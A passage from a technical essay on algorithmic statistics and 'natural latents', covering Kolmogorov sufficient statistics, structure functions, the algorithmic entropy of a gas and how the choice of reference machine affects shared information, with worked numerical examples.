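Often there is only one object, such as the last surviving copy of an old recording, so we can't recover a candidate summary from two regions. A listener can still tell the music from the scratches. If that separation depended only on the object itself, even a one-of-a-kind object could have a summary.

For a single string x, the two conditions for a natural latent, mediation and redundancy, both require K(Λ) + K(x|Λ) to be close to K(x). By the chain rule, this means that K(Λ|x) is close to zero. Every string that a short program can compute from x meets both conditions, including the empty string and x itself, so we need another criterion to decide how much of x belongs in the summary.

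### A set and a position in it

In the early 1970s Kolmogorov proposed to describe x in two steps. The first step specifies a finite set S of strings that includes x, and the second gives the position of x in a list of the members of S. The set is a model of x. It holds the regularities that x shares with the other members, and the position holds everything else. Since the position takes log|S| bits,

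K(x) ≤ K(S) + log|S|

with logarithmic precision, where K(S) is the length of the shortest program that prints every member of S and then halts. The set is *sufficient* for x if the two sides are close, so that the detour through S costs almost nothing. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, call the shortest program for such a set an algorithmic sufficient statistic. The name comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who used "sufficient" for a quantity that keeps everything the data reveal about an unknown parameter.

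Using sets instead of probability distributions loses very little. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) show in *Algorithmic statistics*, with logarithmic precision, that if a distribution P is a good model of x, then so is the set of all strings at least about as probable as x under P.

Suppose x is a string of one million bits, 300,000 of them ones, with no other pattern. Let S be the set of all million-bit strings with exactly 300,000 ones. A program for S needs the length and the number of ones, which take at most about 20 bits each, plus some fixed instructions. S has about 2^881,281 members, so specifying the position of x in S takes 881,281 bits. As with strings in general, hardly any member has a much shorter description given S, so S is sufficient for a typical member. The table compares S with other models of x, leaving out the fixed instructions.

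| Model of x | K(S) | log\|S\| | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All million-bit strings | 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 |
| All those with 300,000 ones | 40 | 881,281 | 881,321 |
| One of 2^400,000 equal parts of that set | 400,040 | 481,281 | 881,321 |
| x alone | 881,321 | 0 | 881,321 |

Every model in the table except the set of all million-bit strings is sufficient. Cutting a set into parts only moves bits from the position to the model. The *minimal sufficient statistic* is the simplest sufficient model, which here is the set of strings with 300,000 ones. It records the number of ones, and the position specifies their arrangement.

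At forty bits, this model is about the size of the logarithmic error for strings of this length, so a theory with logarithmic precision can barely distinguish it from an empty model. Gács and colleagues keep most of their errors down to a constant because a logarithmic error can exceed the length of the whole description of a very regular string.

In ordinary statistics, the number of ones is a sufficient statistic for every record of coin tosses, but under this method it is sufficient only for strings that have no further pattern. Suppose x is the million-bit string 1010…10. A very short program prints x, but specifying its position among all million-bit strings with the same number of ones takes nearly a million bits.

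Requiring only that x be typical of S, meaning that K(x|S) is close to log|S|, allows models whose descriptions waste bits. For example, if x and y are random strings of the same length, x is typical of the set of all strings of that length except y, but any description of that set has to spell out y. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that whenever a set like this wastes bits, there is a simpler set that x fits equally well and that doesn't waste them. They add that someone who proposes a model can't prove to others that x is typical of it, but anyone can compare proposed models by adding the length of each model's description to log|S|.

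### The structure function

Kolmogorov's *structure function* gives the size of the smallest model available for each amount of complexity:

h(α) = min { log|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }

For the million-bit string, h is 1,000,000 when α is about 20, and falls to 881,281 when α reaches 40. After that it falls by one bit for each further bit of α, until it reaches zero at α = 881,321.

The structure function of every string obeys two rules. It falls by at least one bit for each bit added to α, because one can always cut a set into smaller parts. It also never goes below K(x) − α, because a two-part description cannot be shorter than the shortest description. The minimal sufficient statistic is at the point where the curve first reaches this lower limit. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that any curve that obeys both rules and has a short description is approximately the structure function of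 some string.

Strings with the same length and complexity can therefore have very different curves. *Antistochastic* strings are at one extreme. For one with 3,000 bits and a complexity of 1,000, h falls only from 3,000 to 2,000 as α rises to 1,000, and then drops to zero. No model simpler than the string itself is sufficient. Alexey Milovanov discovered that any 1,000 bits of such a string determine the other 2,000, given a logarithmic number of extra bits.

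*Sophistication*, which Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s, puts the same idea in terms of programs. A program P and an input D describe x if P prints x when run on D and halts on every input of D's length. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest P for which the combined length of P and D is within a few bits of K(x). The outputs of P on all inputs as long as D form a finite set containing x, which connects this definition to Kolmogorov's. A string of zeros and a record of coin tosses both have almost no sophistication. Koppel wanted to measure the part of a description that covers an object's "projectible properties", those one could expect to find again in similar objects.

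The requirement that P halt is essential. Gács and colleagues report that without it, the minimal model is nearly empty for every string. This happens because P can then be the reference machine itself, with the shortest program for x as its input.

### Models that fit any string

Vereshchagin and Shen test the theory on a digitised old recording, covered in dust and scratches. They conclude that it does not separate the sound from the scratches as one would hope, because a certain kind of model fits every string equally well. If it did, the minimal sufficient statistic would specify the original sound and the general character of the noise, and the position would specify each scratch. Restoring the sound would then mean finding this statistic.

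To construct these models, let m be the complexity of x, and let N be the number of strings that have a program of at most m bits. Run all those programs in parallel and list each string when it first appears. As a small example, suppose N is 13, which is 8 + 4 + 1, or 1101 in binary. Cut the list into the first eight strings, the next four and the last one. If x is tenth on the list, it belongs to the group of four. Anyone who knows that N has four binary digits and begins with 11 can wait until twelve strings have appeared and take the last four of them. So specifying the group takes two digits, and specifying the position of x in it takes two more.

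The same holds for groups of any size. If x belongs to a group of 2^j strings, the first m − j digits of N specify the group and j bits give x's position in it. The total is m = K(x) bits, so the group is a sufficient model up to a logarithmic term. The construction uses only x's complexity and when x appeared on the list.

Most strings appear early, in the large groups, and need hardly any digits of N. Gács and colleagues give the first 99.9% of the list as an example. For these strings, the minimal sufficient statistic contains little more than the number K(x). A stronger result holds if a model may be a program that lists the members of a set without ever indicating that the list is complete, provided that it gives the set's approximate size. "All strings of complexity at most k" is then a minimal sufficient statistic for every string of complexity k, so the first million or so digits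 of π have the same statistic as most random strings of about 20 bits.

The few strings that appear late need many digits of N, and their models are not empty. Those digits hold information about which programs halt. Someone who knows the first i digits can run the programs until fewer than 2^(m−i) strings are missing from the list. By then, essentially every program of up to i bits that ever halts has done so. No program can solve this halting problem in general, so the digits are real information, but about computation rather than the source of x.

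Other models of the same string have this problem too. Vereshchagin and Shen show that if the structure function falls steeply just before it reaches its lower limit, all minimal sufficient statistics of the string contain the same information. One of them is a group from the list, so they all contain the same information as the first i digits of N. Two unrelated recordings whose models have the same length could then yield the same "original sound".

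Bauwens (2018) qualifies this in *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models*. He proves that the minimal sufficient statistic of x solves the halting problem for all programs shorter than a certain depth of x. This depth increases with the time the shortest programs for x take to run. But he also finds infinitely many strings whose statistic contains other information, amounting to a fixed fraction of the string's length. This happens when a two-part description may exceed K(x) only by a constant. If it may exceed K(x) by slightly more, the smallest model again amounts to halting information. Bauwens describes the extra information as a kind of noise, so it doesn't solve the problem with the recording either.

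Strings with a large minimal statistic are also extremely unlikely to occur. Gács and colleagues show that for any distribution that a program can compute, the probability of drawing a string that needs r digits of N is at most about 2^(−r), apart from a constant factor. For r = 100, 2^(−r) is less than one in 10^30. The argument goes back to Levin. Such a string contains nearly r bits of information about the halting problem, and a random process has only a 2^(−r) chance of producing r bits of information about any fixed string. Levin's independence postulate supports a similar conclusion without assuming a distribution, because a short statement defines the halting problem. Under that postulate, the minimal sufficient statistic of a physical object is always close to empty.

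The minimal sufficient statistic for a scratched recording can leave out the song as well as the scratches, as a calculation derived from the definitions shows with invented numbers. Suppose that the song takes 500,000 bits after the best compression, that the scratches take another 100,000, and that a program can combine them into the recording in a reasonable time. "This song with any scratches" is a sufficient model, with 500,000 bits for the model and 100,000 for the position. "Any song with any scratches" needs almost nothing for the model and 600,000 bits for the position. The totals are equal, so the minimal sufficient statistic is the second, simpler model. The whole song ends up in the position along with the scratches, because once compressed it has no more pattern than they do.

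### Allowing only programs that always halt

One reply is to exclude the counting models because of how they are computed from x. To find the group that contains x, one runs programs until x appears on the list, but this procedure runs forever on a string too complex to be on the list. Vereshchagin and Shen call a model *strong* if a short program computes it from x and halts on every input.

Suppose the second half of x is random, and take as the model all strings of the same length that begin with the same first half. A program that copies the first half of its input always halts, so this model is strong. In general, a model is strong essentially if it is one of the classes in a simple scheme that sorts strings into non-overlapping classes, which is close to the everyday notion of a category. Milovanov proved that some strings have a good strong model even though no counting model of similar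 complexity and size is strong for them, so the requirement does rule out some models.

If models must be strong, some strings have no good model. Vereshchagin and Shen call these strings "strange" and prove that they exist. One such string is 900,000 bits long and has a complexity of 600,000 bits. It has a sufficient model that takes 300,000 bits to describe, and the string's position in that model takes another 300,000. With any strong model that is clearly simpler than the string, the model and the position together take at least about 900,000 bits, which is 300,000 more than the string's complexity. This holds even if the program that computes the model from the string is allowed to be 300,000 bits long. For other strings, strong models do as well as any, and such strings exist for every permitted shape of the structure function. The proof of this is precise only to about √(n log n) bits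 for a string of n bits, or about 4,500 bits for a string of a million.

Strong models have a uniqueness property much like that of natural latents. If a strong sufficient model is minimal among all models, a short program that always halts can compute it from any other sufficient model. In 2016, Vereshchagin and Shen left open whether a model that is minimal only among strong sufficient models can be computed this way from any other strong sufficient model. They also asked whether two strong sufficient models can be merged into a simpler one. For a random string of 1,000 bits, one model might fix bits 1 to 500 and another bits 251 to 750. The natural merger fixes only bits 251 to 500, which both models fix. Whether such a merger exists in general is a question about extractable common information, and the example of the line and the point shows that extraction can fail badly for ordinary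 strings.

Requiring models to be strong removes halting information from them, but it gives no reason to include the song in a model. "Any song with any scratches" is also a strong model, because a program can recognise the format of the recording and halt.

### Choosing the class of models beforehand

The other reply is to allow only models of a certain kind. If x reached us through an unreliable channel, a natural choice is the class of Hamming balls. A Hamming ball contains all strings that differ from some centre in at most r positions. Much of the theory still holds under this restriction, including the link between typicality and total length.

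The choice of class can change the answer completely. Vereshchagin and Shen prove this with a set E of strings spread so thinly that no ball of a given radius contains more than a few of them. For strings of 1,000 bits and balls of radius 110, E can have about 2^500 members. Let x be a random member of E. A short program prints E, so E is a sufficient model for x that carries almost no information, and x's position in E takes 500 bits. A ball of radius 110 that contains x narrows it down to a few members of E, so the ball is at least as complex as x, at about 500 bits. The position of x in the ball takes another 500 bits, which makes 1,000 bits for a string of complexity 500. The only sufficient ball contains nothing except x.

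Earlier, learning background information w could change the information that two objects share by at most K(w) bits. But here, a rule that takes a few lines to state ("use only balls") raises the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic from almost nothing to 500 bits. Two observers who differ only in this rule would disagree by about 500 bits on how much of x is structure.

Gács and colleagues accept that someone has to choose which information is relevant. In a painting, they write, it may be the image, the brush strokes or something finer, depending on one's interest. They recommend first using background information to select a class of models, "establishing what meaning the data can have", and then looking for the best model in that class.

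In *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding*, Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues start from the structure function to measure how similar two images are in concept, a question courts face in copyright cases. They conclude from the two results of Gács and colleagues that minimal sufficient statistics are trivial for most data and otherwise reflect the halting problem. They see this as part of a wider problem, and report a proof that no non-trivial notion of common conceptual information is possible without strong restrictions on the descriptions and on how they are encoded and decoded. They restrict descriptions to sentences in natural language and measure the length of each sentence with a language model, a choice they acknowledge isn't canonical.

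The argument is convincing for a single object, but it would be too strong as a claim about everything that two objects have in common. When the programs are unrestricted, a random block that two strings share is a natural latent over them. But the block may be meaningless static, and sharing static doesn't give two photographs a concept in common. A natural latent summarizes whatever is shared, whether or not it has the meaning that Achille and colleagues are looking for.

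### What a second copy adds

A second recording of the same song, with different scratches, changes the totals. *Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning* extends the theory to several strings that all come from one unknown set, where the goal is to find a small, simple set that contains them all. Here are the totals for describing the set once and then giving each recording's position in it, using the invented numbers from before.

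| Recordings | Any song, any scratches | This song, any scratches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| 2 | 1,200,000 | 700,000 |
| 10 | 6,000,000 | 1,500,000 |

With one recording, treating the song as noise doesn't make the total description any longer. With two, leaving the song out of the model means encoding it twice, once for each recording. The mediation condition rules this out, so the summary can't be empty. The redundancy condition excludes the scratches, because one recording's scratches can't be recovered from another recording. The song is therefore a natural latent over the recordings, even though it is as patternless as before.

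Halting information is harder to rule out, because a natural latent can contain it, though only if every object does. If we cut the antistochastic string of 3,000 bits into three blocks of 1,000, each block determines the whole string, so any block is a natural latent over all three. The structure function of this string drops steeply at the end, so those 1,000 bits amount to the solution of the halting problem for programs of up to about 1,000 bits. The definition of a natural latent therefore doesn't always exclude halting information, but ordinary objects are very unlikely to contain any.

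The advantage also depends on keeping the objects separate. If the ten recordings are joined into one long string, "any ten recordings of any one song" is a sufficient model of that string. This model takes almost no bits to specify, so the information about which song it is goes back into the string's position in the set the model describes. Using the theory of several objects therefore requires choosing how to divide the data into objects, just as using the theory of a single object requires choosing a class of models.

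That division may be easier to find in the world than a class of models, and even a single object can be divided this way. If one cuts the million-bit string with 300,000 ones in half, the proportion of ones in each half is within about a tenth of a percentage point of the proportion in the whole string, so the halves agree on roughly its first ten binary digits. How much the parts share depends on where one cuts. The left and right channels of a stereo recording share nearly the whole song, while its first and second minutes share only the instruments, the key and any repeated parts of the tune.

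## A gas in a box: what the shortest description of a physical system keeps

Gas at equilibrium is the standard example of a natural latent. Describing every atom takes an enormous number of digits, but the expected summary is a single number, the temperature. The Topos Institute slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, by Wentworth, show rows of decimals next to the gas law PV = nRT. The usual argument for temperature relies on a probability distribution over the states of the gas. The shortest description of one box in one state may keep something other than temperature.

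Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, turns a state of a gas into a string by laying a fine grid over the possible positions and momenta and recording which cells contain an atom. Quantum mechanics sets the size of the smallest useful cell. For a typical state, the complexity of the string agrees with the entropy given by the Sackur–Tetrode equation, the textbook formula for an ideal gas. For helium at room temperature and pressure, the formula gives about 22 bits per atom, or about 5 × 10²³ bits for a litre. Doubling the volume at the same temperature adds one bit per atom, needed to record which half of the volume the atom is in.

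### A reversible law barely changes the total

Suppose that a box has finitely many possible states and that a one-to-one law D takes each state to the next. After t steps, the starting state s₀ has become s_t. A program that contains s₀, D and t can print s_t, and because the law also runs backwards, a program that contains s_t, D and t can print s₀. So

|K(s_t) − K(s₀)| ≤ K(t) + K(D) + O(1)

Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) bound K(t) in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*. The universe is less than 2²⁰³ Planck times old, so fewer than 219 bits, plus a constant, are enough to state any duration up to its present age.

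Suppose half a litre of helium expands to fill a litre. The textbook increase in entropy is one bit per atom, or about 2.4 × 10²² bits, but a short reversible law can add only a few hundred bits to the shortest description of the atoms' positions and momenta. The positions alone do become harder to describe. But if we reversed every momentum, all the atoms would return to the half of the box where they started, so the positions and momenta together still contain that information.

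Zurek calculated how slowly a system's complexity grows from a simple start. If the law takes the system through nearly all of its P states before repeating, the complexity takes about √P steps to get halfway to its equilibrium value. For the litre of helium, P has more than 10²³ digits. Zurek notes that real gases relax far faster than this.

### A gas grown from a short seed

The state of a simulated gas is a string of 10¹² bits, which a short one-to-one law updates at each step. A short program expands a random seed σ of 10,000 bits into the starting state. After about a trillion steps, a number that takes 40 bits to write, we cut the box into ten regions x₁, …, x₁₀ of 10¹¹ bits each. The derivation below leaves out the fixed length of the law and the instructions. Each use of the chain rule may also add an error on the order of 13 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 10,000.

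1. Given the seed, a program needs only the time and the number of the region to print xᵢ. This address takes 40 + 4 bits, so K(xᵢ|σ) is at most 44 and K(xᵢ) is at most 10,044.
2. By the chain rule, K(σ|xᵢ) = K(σ) + K(xᵢ|σ) − K(xᵢ), which is at most 10,044 − K(xᵢ). A region therefore reveals the seed if its own complexity is close to 10,044 bits.
3. To find the seed, a program can try every seed, time and region number until the simulation produces xᵢ. There are about 2^10,044 combinations of the relevant size but 2^(10¹¹) possible regions, so if the law scrambles the state thoroughly, a wrong seed should practically never match.
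4. The seed and the time determine all ten regions, so K(x₁,…,x₁₀) is about 10,040.

Step 3 is an assumption about the law, and it can fail. Early on, a distant region may depend on only part of the seed. A region must also be large enough to hold 10,000 bits, though at 22 bits per atom, about 450 helium atoms are enough.

The table compares four candidates for the summary. A program can compute each of them from any one region, so they all satisfy redundancy. The temperature is specified with 17 bits, which is about as precisely as it can be estimated from one region of this size.

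| Candidate | Its length | Each region, given it | Total for ten regions | Excess over 10,040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10,044 | 100,440 | 90,400 |
| Temperature | 17 | 10,027 | 100,287 | 90,247 |
| Seed | 10,000 | 44 | 10,440 | 400 |
| Seed and time | 10,040 | 4 | 10,080 | 40 |

The temperature fails mediation by about 90,000 bits, which is hardly better than an empty summary. If all the regions come from the same moment, the natural latent is the seed and the time. If they come from ten unrelated moments, the natural latent is the seed alone, and each region's time belongs in its own address.

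If the box is cut into 1,000 regions, each label takes about 10 bits, so the seed and the time exceed the shortest description by about 10,000 bits, as much as the length of the seed. But the uniqueness bound divides this excess by n − 1, so any other mediator can still lack only about 10 bits of the seed.

If the universe grew from a short seed under a short deterministic law, that seed would be the natural latent of two trees, of two gears, and of a tree and a gear. The hypothesis would hold for observers with unlimited computing power, but the abstraction they agreed on would be useless for telling things apart. K does not depend on running time, so the seed would count as the latent even though no physical observer could search 2^10,000 seeds to find it.

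### A patternless start

Temperature works better as a summary if the starting state s₀ has no short description. Suppose the gas now has N = 10¹² sites, each with either no energy or one unit, and the law conserves the total number of units, M = 0.3N. The energy per site, q = M/N, stands in for temperature. Suppose also that s₀ has no pattern apart from its total energy, so K(s₀|M) is about log|S_M|, where S_M is the set of all states with M units. The rest is again a derivation.

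1. The law maps S_M onto itself one-to-one, so K(s_t|M) can fall below log|S_M| by at most K(t) + K(D) plus a constant. Let us allow 300 bits for this and for other small descriptions, for any t up to a trillion.
2. Consider the states in which a particular region of m = 10¹¹ sites has an energy per site that differs from q by more than δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard counting bound, limits them to a fraction 2e^(−2mδ²) of S_M. Giving such a state's position in a list of these exceptions would save about 2.9mδ² bits. No description can save more than 300, so δ is at most about 3 in 100,000.
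3. Given q, a Shannon code describes the ten regions separately in about 881 billion bits altogether. One region's surplus of energy is another's deficit, so the deviations from q cancel in the total. By step 1, the joint description can be shorter only by those 300 bits and about 20 more.

Given the energy per site, ten regions of about 88 billion bits each share at most a few hundred bits. Every region also has nearly the same energy per site at every step up to a trillion. This result holds for one particular starting state, which is assumed to have no pattern. That assumption replaces the probabilities in the probabilistic version, which would hold for almost all starting states.

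Unfortunately, the summary is tiny. Two regions share only about 17 bits through their energy, so an empty summary over ten regions would need about 9 × 17 = 153 extra bits, which is less than the error we allowed. As with the biased die, the theorem can't distinguish the correct summary from an empty one. Real gases have the same problem, because the number of digits that a region records grows only with the logarithm of its size.

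Macroscopic quantities become a clear natural latent only when there are many of them. If the gas is a mixture of 100 substances and every concentration can be read from each region to 17 bits, the regions share about 1,700 bits. Leaving these out would make the description of ten regions about 15,300 bits longer, which is far more than the error.

### Independence of the start and the law

A gas that has just expanded from the left half of its box started from an atypical state of the whole box. If that state had no pattern except that every atom was in the left half, its complexity was one bit per atom below the equilibrium value, and a short reversible law keeps the complexity at that value as the gas expands. If each region later looks like ordinary gas on its own, the lengths of the regions' separate descriptions, given the temperature, add up to the full equilibrium value. That total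 is one bit per atom more than the length of the joint description, so for the litre of helium the temperature fails mediation by about 2.4 × 10²² bits.

If we cut the box into two regions, they share all these bits. It seems unlikely that any short string could both account for these bits and be recovered from each region alone, so this gas may have no natural latent, just as the line and the point have none. The temperature is a good summary again only if something removes these correlations.

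Janzing and colleagues show that complexity cannot fall if the starting state and the law share no information, and they derive an arrow of time from this result. They illustrate it with particles packed into one corner of a grid. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, a packed block of 250 by 400 takes about 17 bits to describe, while a typical scattering of the same 100,000 particles takes about 469,000 bits. A law that packed the scattered particles into the corner would have to contain information about that particular scattering.

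This covers more cases than Zurek's simple start, because under a fixed short law the starting state only has to be independent of t. It fits the familiar fact that gases mix and don't unmix. But Ebtekar and Hutter object that it says too little about why entropy rises. They prove that for any computable one-to-one law f,

K(f(x)) − K(x) = I(f(x):f) − I(x:f)

up to a constant. If x is independent of f, the last term is zero. The increase in complexity is then exactly the information that the later state contains about the law, which cannot exceed K(f). Janzing and colleagues have a good example of such information. Particles that bounce off a rough wall know nothing of its shape beforehand, in the sense that their positions share no information with it, but their positions afterwards do.

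A short law therefore can't turn the packed block into a scattering that takes 469,000 bits to describe. Janzing and colleagues admit that the scattered state could have a hidden pattern but set this aside as unlikely. But if the law is short and has run for a moderate number of steps, the scattered state must have one.

Ebtekar and Hutter conclude that a substantial rise in entropy requires randomness. A short random rule and a record of its coin tosses amount to a very complex one-to-one law. If the tosses are independent of the starting state, complexity cannot fall and may rise by one bit per toss.

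In a deterministic world, these coin tosses can come from the starting state. Ebtekar and Hutter describe *multibaker maps*, simple reversible systems that look random at the scale of their cells, although only the starting state contains any randomness. Roughly, each step stretches the system so that one more digit of the starting position affects which cell the system is in. The state of the cells can then become more complex at every step, although the law is short and the exact state evolves deterministically.

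This repairs Wentworth's appeal to chaos in the billiards exchange. Chaos amplifies low-order digits, and the argument doesn't require anyone to be uncertain about them, provided they have no pattern and no connection to the law. In an expanding gas, enough such digits could raise the complexity at the scale of the cells to its equilibrium value, and the temperature would then mediate again. But if the digits came from a short seed, the seed would again be the natural latent.

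### Entropy for a single microstate

Boltzmann's entropy is the logarithm of the number of microstates (exact arrangements of the atoms) that look the same macroscopically. Zurek wanted a quantity that tells an observer how much work can be extracted from a system after measuring it. If d is the data that the observer has recorded, Zurek's physical entropy is

S_d = H_d + K(d)

Here H_d is the Shannon entropy of what the observer still doesn't know. Suppose an observer checks whether each of 1,000 atoms is in the left or right half of a box. At first, H_d is 1,000 bits and the record is empty. If the positions have no pattern, each measurement moves one bit from H_d to K(d), and their sum stays at 1,000 bits. If the atoms alternate between left and right, the finished record compresses to about 10 bits, and the observer can use the other 990 bits to extract work.

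*An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) points out that Zurek's formula is a two-part description of the microstate, much like Kolmogorov's description of an object by a set and the object's position in it. With enough data, the sum of the two parts approaches the complexity of the microstate. Until then, calculating H_d requires probabilities, and d depends on what the observer has measured.

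Péter Gács replaced the observer's record in 1994 with a fixed division of the possible states into cells. In Gács's definition, the entropy of a state in cell x is

S(x) = K(x) + log π(x)

where π(x) is the volume of the cell. We can compare two divisions of a million-site version of the simulated gas with 300,000 units of energy. One puts all the states with this energy into a single cell, and the other gives each state its own cell of volume 1. The lengths for the patternless state carry over from the million-bit string with 300,000 ones in the previous section.

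| State and type of cell | K(x) | log π(x) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patternless state, large cell | 40 | 881,281 | 881,321 |
| Patternless state, own cell | 881,321 | 0 | 881,321 |
| First 300,000 sites filled, large cell | 40 | 881,281 | 881,321 |
| First 300,000 sites filled, own cell | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If each state had its own cell, Boltzmann's formula would give both states an entropy of zero. Gács's formula includes the description of the cell, so the patternless state has the same entropy under both divisions. The orderly state gets a lower value when the cells are small enough to reveal its order.

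Ebtekar and Hutter build on Gács's definition to prove a second law for individual states. If the cells evolve by a memoryless random process with a short description, then with probability greater than 1 − δ the entropy falls by less than K(elapsed time) + log 1/δ, up to a constant. Even if we insist on odds of 2^1,000 to 1, the bound allows a fall of little more than 1,200 bits, far too small to notice in a litre of gas.

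They also give an example in which averaging over possibilities misleads. A robot tosses a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The Shannon entropy of the mixture of the two outcomes suggests that about half a charge of work is available. But the battery is either full or empty, and the entropy of its actual state reflects which it is.

### Where the volumes and cells come from

The volume π in Gács's formula is the ordinary volume in the space of positions and momenta. This choice isn't arbitrary, because the laws of classical mechanics conserve that volume. But conservation of volume doesn't determine which starting states are typical, and theories of randomness for continuous states start from a given probability measure.

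Dekkers and Landsman, in *Irreversibility and randomness*, define Boltzmann's "molecular chaos" as algorithmic randomness relative to such a measure. For a dilute gas, their measure makes the particles independent at the start. *Microscopic Reversibility and Macroscopic Irreversibility* (2019) shows how much macroscopic behaviour depends on the choice of measure, using a version of the Kac ring, a toy model in which balls move around a circle and change colour at marked places. The usual macroscopic behaviour holds for every algorithmically random starting state. But because the law is reversible, the paper can also construct a measure under which Boltzmann's entropy falls along typical histories.

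*Generalized Stat Mech*, a post, uses Boltzmann's approach to derive the second law and tries to do so without statistics. The argument works if each macrostate determines the next one. All the microstates in the first macrostate then end up in the second, so if the physical law maps microstates one-to-one, the second macrostate must be at least as large. The post acknowledges that macrostates are only approximately this predictable, and that handling the approximation probably requires statistics. A few microstates will end up in other macrostates, and a measure is needed to establish that they are few.

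The choice of cells is harder to justify. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) notes that Boltzmann's entropy is very sensitive to this choice. *The Boltzmann Entropy and Randomness Tests* (2026) argues that the algorithmic correction makes entropy less dependent on the cells, because different divisions all approximate the same fine-grained entropy. This helps when comparing divisions but poses a problem for the second law, because the fine-grained entropy barely changes under a short reversible law.

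Zurek illustrates this difficulty with a grid whose cells deform along with the gas, so that each cell always contains the same histories. The gas then never changes cells, and its coarse-grained entropy stays constant. Zurek proposes counting the description of the grid as part of the description of the gas, and thinks this rules out such grids because they are too complex.

The bound on K(s_t) suggests that a short description is not enough to pick out the cells in which entropy rises. The original grid, the law and the time determine the deformed grid, so if the law is short, the deformed grid takes only a few hundred more bits to describe than the original, however twisted its cells have become. If we used the grid as deformed by some time T to measure entropy from the beginning, the entropy of an expanding gas could fall until T.

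Ebtekar and Hutter instead require the process to be memoryless from one cell to the next. They assume that suitable cells exist, and say that characterising them remains an open problem. Temperature and pressure are enough for a gas that mixes quickly, but a computer's memory needs a separate cell for each setting of its bits, even if every setting has the same temperature.

Ordinary cells also group states in which each particle is in nearly the same place, whereas deformed cells group states that look quite different. Nearness in space is a fact about the world, and the hypothesis already relies on it when it divides the world into regions. But description length doesn't supply it, so it is an additional assumption. Even with that assumption, Zurek concludes that some of the grid's subjectivity remains in the choice of the universal computer used to measure description length.

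## Two reference machines: whether the choice of machine is the observer's choice

Zurek's doubt about the universal computer applies to every complexity in the previous sections, because each one is a program length on an unspecified reference machine. Two observers with different machines get different lengths, so they may disagree about what two objects share. The invariance theorem limits how much the lengths can differ.

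### How far the numbers can shift

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proves the theorem in a few lines. Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can imitate any machine, there is a string q that makes it behave like V. Whenever U reads q followed by a program p, it prints what V would print on p alone. In other words, q is an interpreter for V's language. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then q followed by p prints x on U, so

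K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a

where a is the length of the shortest interpreter for V on U. In the same way, K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b, where b is the length of the shortest interpreter for U on V. Neither a nor b depends on x, and the larger of the two is the invariance constant c.

The formula for I(x:y) adds two complexities and subtracts a third, so changing the machine can shift the result by up to 2a + b in one direction and a + 2b in the other, neither of which exceeds 3c.

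A contrived machine shows that the shift can be this large. Let s be a record of a million coin tosses. Suppose V prints s when its input is a single 0, and runs an ordinary program for U only if the program comes after a million 1s. Both interpreters are about a million bits long, because one has to contain s and the other the million 1s. On U, two copies of s share about a million bits. On V, each copy has a one-bit program but the pair takes about two million bits, so the copies share about −2,000,000 bits. Mutual information can be negative only by an error that is usually small, but the error includes a constant that depends on the machine, and for V that constant is very large.

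### A million bits wired in

Müller gives a simpler example of an unnatural machine. It prints s on input 0, and if the input begins with 1, it runs the rest as an ordinary program. This gives s itself a one-bit program. The shortest program for a longer object that contains s is no shorter than before, because ordinary programs cannot use the stored copy.

A small change makes the stored copy available to every program. Let V run p on U, with s as an extra input when V reads 0p and without s when it reads 1p. Then K_V(x) is about K_U(x|s), so measuring complexity on V means treating s as background information. Now let x be s followed by three million random bits, and let y be s followed by another three million.

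| Complexity in bits | On U | On V |
|---|---|---|
| x | 4,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| y | 4,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| The pair | 7,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Shared by x and y | 1,000,000 | 0 |

An observer who uses U finds that s is the natural latent of the two objects, while one who uses V finds that the objects have nothing in common, so their natural latent is the empty string. Neither is mistaken. They differ as the newcomer to DNA and the geneticist do, except that the geneticist can say what she already knows, while the observer using V may not know that the machine contains s.

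Choosing a machine is also much like choosing a prior, the probabilities a Bayesian assigns before seeing any data. A universal machine fed random bits prints x with probability roughly 2^(−K(x)), so every extra bit of program length halves the probability. Müller's machine raises the probability of s from about 2^(−1,000,000) to more than one half. In *Solomonoff induction*, the usual Bayesian position is that rationality requires coherent probabilities but doesn't determine the prior. The prior expresses a person's assumptions about the world, which have no absolute justification.

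Using program length therefore replaces the choice of a distribution with the choice of a machine, so an assumption remains. This is still an improvement, because two priors can differ without limit. One may give probability zero to something that has probability one under the other, and the point mass on the actual world makes all shared information zero. No universal machine can do that, because its complexities never differ from another universal machine's by more than a constant.

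### Natural latents on two machines

Wentworth and Lorell allow for different machines by adding the number of bits needed to simulate one on the other to the slack. The bound for n strings in the section on the two agents determines how much disagreement this permits. Suppose Alice uses U and Bob uses V, and each has found an exact natural latent over the same n strings. We want to know how many extra bits Alice's machine needs to compute her latent from Bob's.

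1. Attach an interpreter for V to Bob's latent, which takes a bits. All of Bob's descriptions of the individual strings now work on Alice's machine too.
2. Bob's total description length was K_V(x₁,…,xₙ), which is at most b bits more than Alice's shortest joint description. Adding the interpreter makes the excess at most a + b. Bob's latent with the interpreter is therefore a mediator on Alice's machine with slack a + b.
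3. By the earlier bound, this mediator determines Alice's latent up to (a + b)/(n − 1) bits.
4. If Alice starts from Bob's latent alone, she also has to supply the interpreter.

The total is at most

a + (a + b)/(n − 1)

to logarithmic precision. Going the other way, Alice can compute Bob's latent from hers with at most n·a/(n − 1) extra bits, which is no more than this. If a and b both equal c, the bound is 3c for two strings and 1.02c for 101 strings.

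More examples of a drink therefore help only up to a point, because the length of one full simulation program always remains. This is unavoidable, since the owner of the machine with s wired in disagrees with the owner of U by a million bits however many objects contain s.

### Real interpreters and real summaries

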